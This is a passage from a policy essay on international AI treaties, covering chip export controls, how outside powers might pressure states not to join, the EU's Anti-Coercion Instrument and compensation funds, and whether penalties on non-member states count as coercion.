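| Who controls the chips | Their owners, under national licences; members limit exports | The United States and its allies, through export controls | Their owners, under monitoring led by the United States and China |
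| What members receive | Trade with other members, help with monitoring companies | Cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | The right to make and run AI chips under supervision |
| What outsiders lose | Sales of goods that rely on their AI; chips | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models | Chips and the equipment to make them |
| Protection if an outside power retaliates | No common defence or compensation | No common defence or compensation | None for a state punished for joining |

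The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state might have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and anyone using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so they would not have to pay for their own technical agency.

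In the stronger version of the plan, a state would also have to restrict trade with uncertified states to keep its own certificate. Members would punish offenders by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so, whereas members of most treaties can leave punishment to others. But if one of a few key markets left, others might follow rather than lose trade with it, and the system could collapse. An outside power would therefore do best to concentrate its pressure on those markets.

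There is some evidence that certifying states works. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They note that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen, so a certificate may be better evidence of good laws than of good results. For AI, a certificate would also leave out military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead.

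O'Keefe pays more attention to what poorer countries would get. He argues that they should help design the benefits from the start, and he expects China to compete by offering aid with fewer conditions. He also warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the rules. Providing access through a member's servers avoids this problem, but it gives the state that runs the servers a way to pressure the others.

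The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has the harshest terms for outsiders. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Members could normally buy chips from each other but not sell them to non-parties. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. An outside power that paid a member to leave would also have to make up for the loss of those clusters. Members could impose sanctions on any country that worked towards superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

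The draft does forbid members from punishing each other for a justified action of this sort. But a small member under pressure from the United States or China would get little help. It could complain to the executive council, but the council would initially consist of those two countries and decide by consensus, so the accused state could block any remedy.

### When the outside power supplies the chips

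All three proposals, like the ozone treaty, work best with the United States as a member. O'Keefe bases his on American leadership, and Scher and colleagues argue that nearly all other states would follow if the United States and China joined. Trager and colleagues allow a smaller group to start, but their proposal still needs large markets to take part. In late 2026, the most likely source of pressure against a global agreement is the United States, which also holds most of the world's AI computing power.

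If the United States stays out, a ban on selling chips to non-parties does little, because outsiders can buy from American companies. The members risk losing supplies instead. In the numerical example, the trade measure might then reduce the value of staying out by only 0.5 instead of 2. Staying out would be worth 5.5, so the state would not join.

American researchers have already recommended using AI technology to win partners. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommended investment abroad, data-centre partnerships and better access to AI applications. The aim was to make the United States the preferred partner and reduce other countries' desire for their own frontier computing. Both reports focused on keeping America's lead in AI, but the same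 deals could also be used to keep countries out of a treaty.

A supplier does not fully control its chips after selling them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls assume a government can check who uses a chip and for what, detect resale through other countries and prevent access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A country that lost its American licences might therefore still rent computing power elsewhere, at least for a time. But the same gaps would weaken a treaty's ban on supplying countries outside it.

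Members without the chips can still restrict access to their markets. Two European cases suggest when this works against a larger power.

In January 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for the emissions of all flights to and from its airports, including the parts outside Europe. China told its airlines not to take part, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up billions of dollars' worth of orders for its planes. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from complying. In November the EU suspended the charge on flights to and from other continents, officially to give the UN's aviation body time to agree on a global scheme. The EU had a large market, but the outside powers could hurt a major European company, and some European governments did not think the charge was worth that risk.

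The EU has had more success with personal data. Its law restricts transfers to countries that the European Commission does not consider safe, in effect certifying jurisdictions. The United States has negotiated three arrangements with the EU, because the EU's highest court struck down the first two. In 2022, President Biden limited how American intelligence agencies may collect and use foreigners' data in order to obtain the third. American companies wanted access to the European market and pressed their government to settle. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts while no arrangement was in force, which eased the pressure.

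These cases differ in many ways, but in the second the outside power's companies had a strong interest in a settlement. An AI treaty without the United States would have a better chance if it let American developers earn a certificate at reasonable cost, for example by submitting to safety tests, than if it shut them out until the United States joined. Members could also restrict supplies of chipmaking equipment, as the middle-power proposal suggests, but that would expose them to a greater risk of retaliation.

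### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

None of the three proposals would defend a state that an outside power punished for joining. The EU already has a law for such cases, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect on 27 December 2023. The idea gained support after 2021, when Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name and China blocked most Lithuanian exports. China also pressed international companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

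The law protects only the EU and its 27 member states, although the Commission can coordinate with other countries that face similar pressure. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state take or drop a decision that is theirs to make. A threat to cancel Dutch chip licences if the Netherlands ratified an AI treaty would probably qualify. The law would not cover a threat to withdraw military protection, such as the one Sweden reportedly received over the nuclear ban treaty, because that does not affect trade or investment.

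The process has four steps:

1. The Commission investigates, normally for no more than four months.
2. It asks the Council, where the member states vote, to declare that coercion has taken place. This requires at least 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the population, and should take eight to ten weeks.
3. The EU tries to persuade the other country to stop, through talks, mediation or a court.
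4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, unless enough member states object.

Countermeasures must be proportionate to the harm. They can include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, banking or intellectual property rights. The last group matters most against the United States, which sells the EU far more services than it buys. In theory, the EU could respond to a threat over chips by restricting American software or cloud companies.

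By December 2026, the EU was not publicly known to have used the instrument. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports, although some governments had wanted to prepare the instrument for use. In January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, six of them EU members. President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument, and Trump dropped the tariffs within days, after talks with NATO's secretary-general. The prospect of retaliation may have influenced him, but financial markets had also fallen, and he said he had reached the outline of a deal.

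A law can deter without anyone using it, as the ozone treaty's trade limits did. But the EU's reluctance to use its law in 2025 suggests that an outside power can expect hesitation. The investigation and declaration alone may take about six months, while a government threatened before a treaty vote may have a week to decide. Four or more member states with over 35 per cent of the EU's population can also block the declaration, and some of them may have more to fear from the outside power than the threatened state does.

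### Defence and compensation in an AI treaty

A similar clause in an AI treaty would have to cover the penalties outside powers are likely to use. Besides tariffs, these include refused chip licences, cancelled cloud services, cuts in aid and visa bans on negotiators. The clause should also apply from signature, because the pressure will be strongest before a state ratifies.

Drafters could speed up the response by having an independent panel decide, perhaps within two weeks, whether a threat had taken place, and letting its finding stand unless two-thirds of the members rejected it. An outside power would then have to win over two-thirds of the members to block a response, instead of just a minority. Members would also need to agree on countermeasures in advance and apply them together, so that the outside power could not single out the state that acted first. But countermeasures can start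 a trade war that costs members more than the original penalty, and the clause would not deter threats if members were too afraid to use it.

Compensation is less confrontational. In the example, if a fund promised to cover slightly more than a third of the threatened loss of 10, the expected penalty would fall from 3 to just under 2. Joining would then be worth just over 6, so the state would join. This costs the fund about 1 per state on average, the same as raising the side payment would, but the fund pays only if the outside power carries out its threat.

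The fund may run short if an outside power punishes many members at the same time. With ten such members, the average cost would be 10, but the fund would need about 33 to pay them all at once. It would therefore need reserves or firm pledges from rich members, the ones an outside power would press not to contribute.

Governments have paid this kind of compensation before. After the UN imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, richer countries pledged more than $10 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which lost trade and other income because of the crisis. When China cut off trade with Lithuania, the European Commission allowed the Lithuanian government to give affected companies up to €130 million in support. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme for the region. Lithuania kept the Taiwanese office open, but it could hold out more easily than many small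 states because most of its trade was with other European countries. In both cases donors arranged the help after the damage had begun, whereas a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would need the promise of help beforehand.

The fund's managers would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary commercial losses. If an American company cancels a data centre after a country ratifies, it may be obeying Washington or may have found cheaper electricity elsewhere. The fund could pay automatically when an outside power publicly threatens a penalty and then imposes it, and examine other claims case by case. This would again favour outside powers that keep their threats private.

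Money also cannot replace everything a country might lose. If no other supplier will sell it advanced chips, members would have to offer it computing time in their own data centres, which they could set aside in advance. This should work for a hospital or university that needs an existing AI system, but not for a company trying to build a frontier model. No fund could replace American military protection, so a fund would help least in the states that rely most on that protection.

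### Whether penalties on non-parties are also coercion

A government that objects to American threats over a treaty seems to have little right to threaten countries that refuse to join one. If members stop buying from a country that used to sell to them, staying out leaves that country worse off than before. By that measure, this is as much a threat as a penalty for joining would be. Denying the country money from the treaty's fund is different, because it never had that money.

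Defenders of trade limits can reply that staying out may harm others. A country that kept making CFCs damaged everyone's ozone layer, and a country that hosts a dangerous AI project could put its neighbours at risk. They can add that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits dealt only with the chemicals causing the damage, while the United States threatened negotiators' visas over a charge on ships' emissions. The protocol also exempted non-parties that could show they met its limits on those chemicals, so countries could avoid the trade penalty without joining.

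Trade law makes a similar distinction. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. They accepted the aim, but objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 they accepted a revised version, under which a country could qualify with a different programme that worked about as well.

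The AI proposals do not all pass this test. Trager and colleagues would certify states mainly on how they regulate AI, and would let each state choose its own methods. But in the stronger version of their proposal, a state with excellent safety rules could still lose its certificate for trading with an uncertified neighbour. Scher and colleagues go further and would deny AI chips to all non-parties, including any that accept the same limits but reject a council run by Washington and Beijing. They suggest a special arrangement that would let Taiwan follow the rules and accept inspections without being a party. Offering every country the same arrangement would answer much of the objection.

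The threat of force is harder to defend. A treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights without its consent, so members could promise not to object to an attack on a non-party's data centres, but they could not make the attack lawful. The draft relies on self-defence, which the UN Charter refers to "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject the idea that it covers a danger that has not yet appeared. The draft threatens force against work on superintelligence, not against refusal to join. If a country nevertheless joined because it feared an attack, it might later argue that its consent was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

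Harm is also a limited justification for penalties, because governments disagree about what is harmful. The evidence against CFCs was strong by the time the trade limits began, and the parties kept a scientific panel to review it. Experts disagree much more about the danger from advanced AI. The United States could likewise claim that a treaty harms it by slowing medical progress or helping China. Whether a side's penalties count as protection or coercion therefore depends on whether it is right about the risk. Until the evidence is clearer, the case is stronger for penalties that apply only to the risky technology, exempt outsiders who follow the same safety rules, and are decided by a body that the outsiders' rivals do not control.
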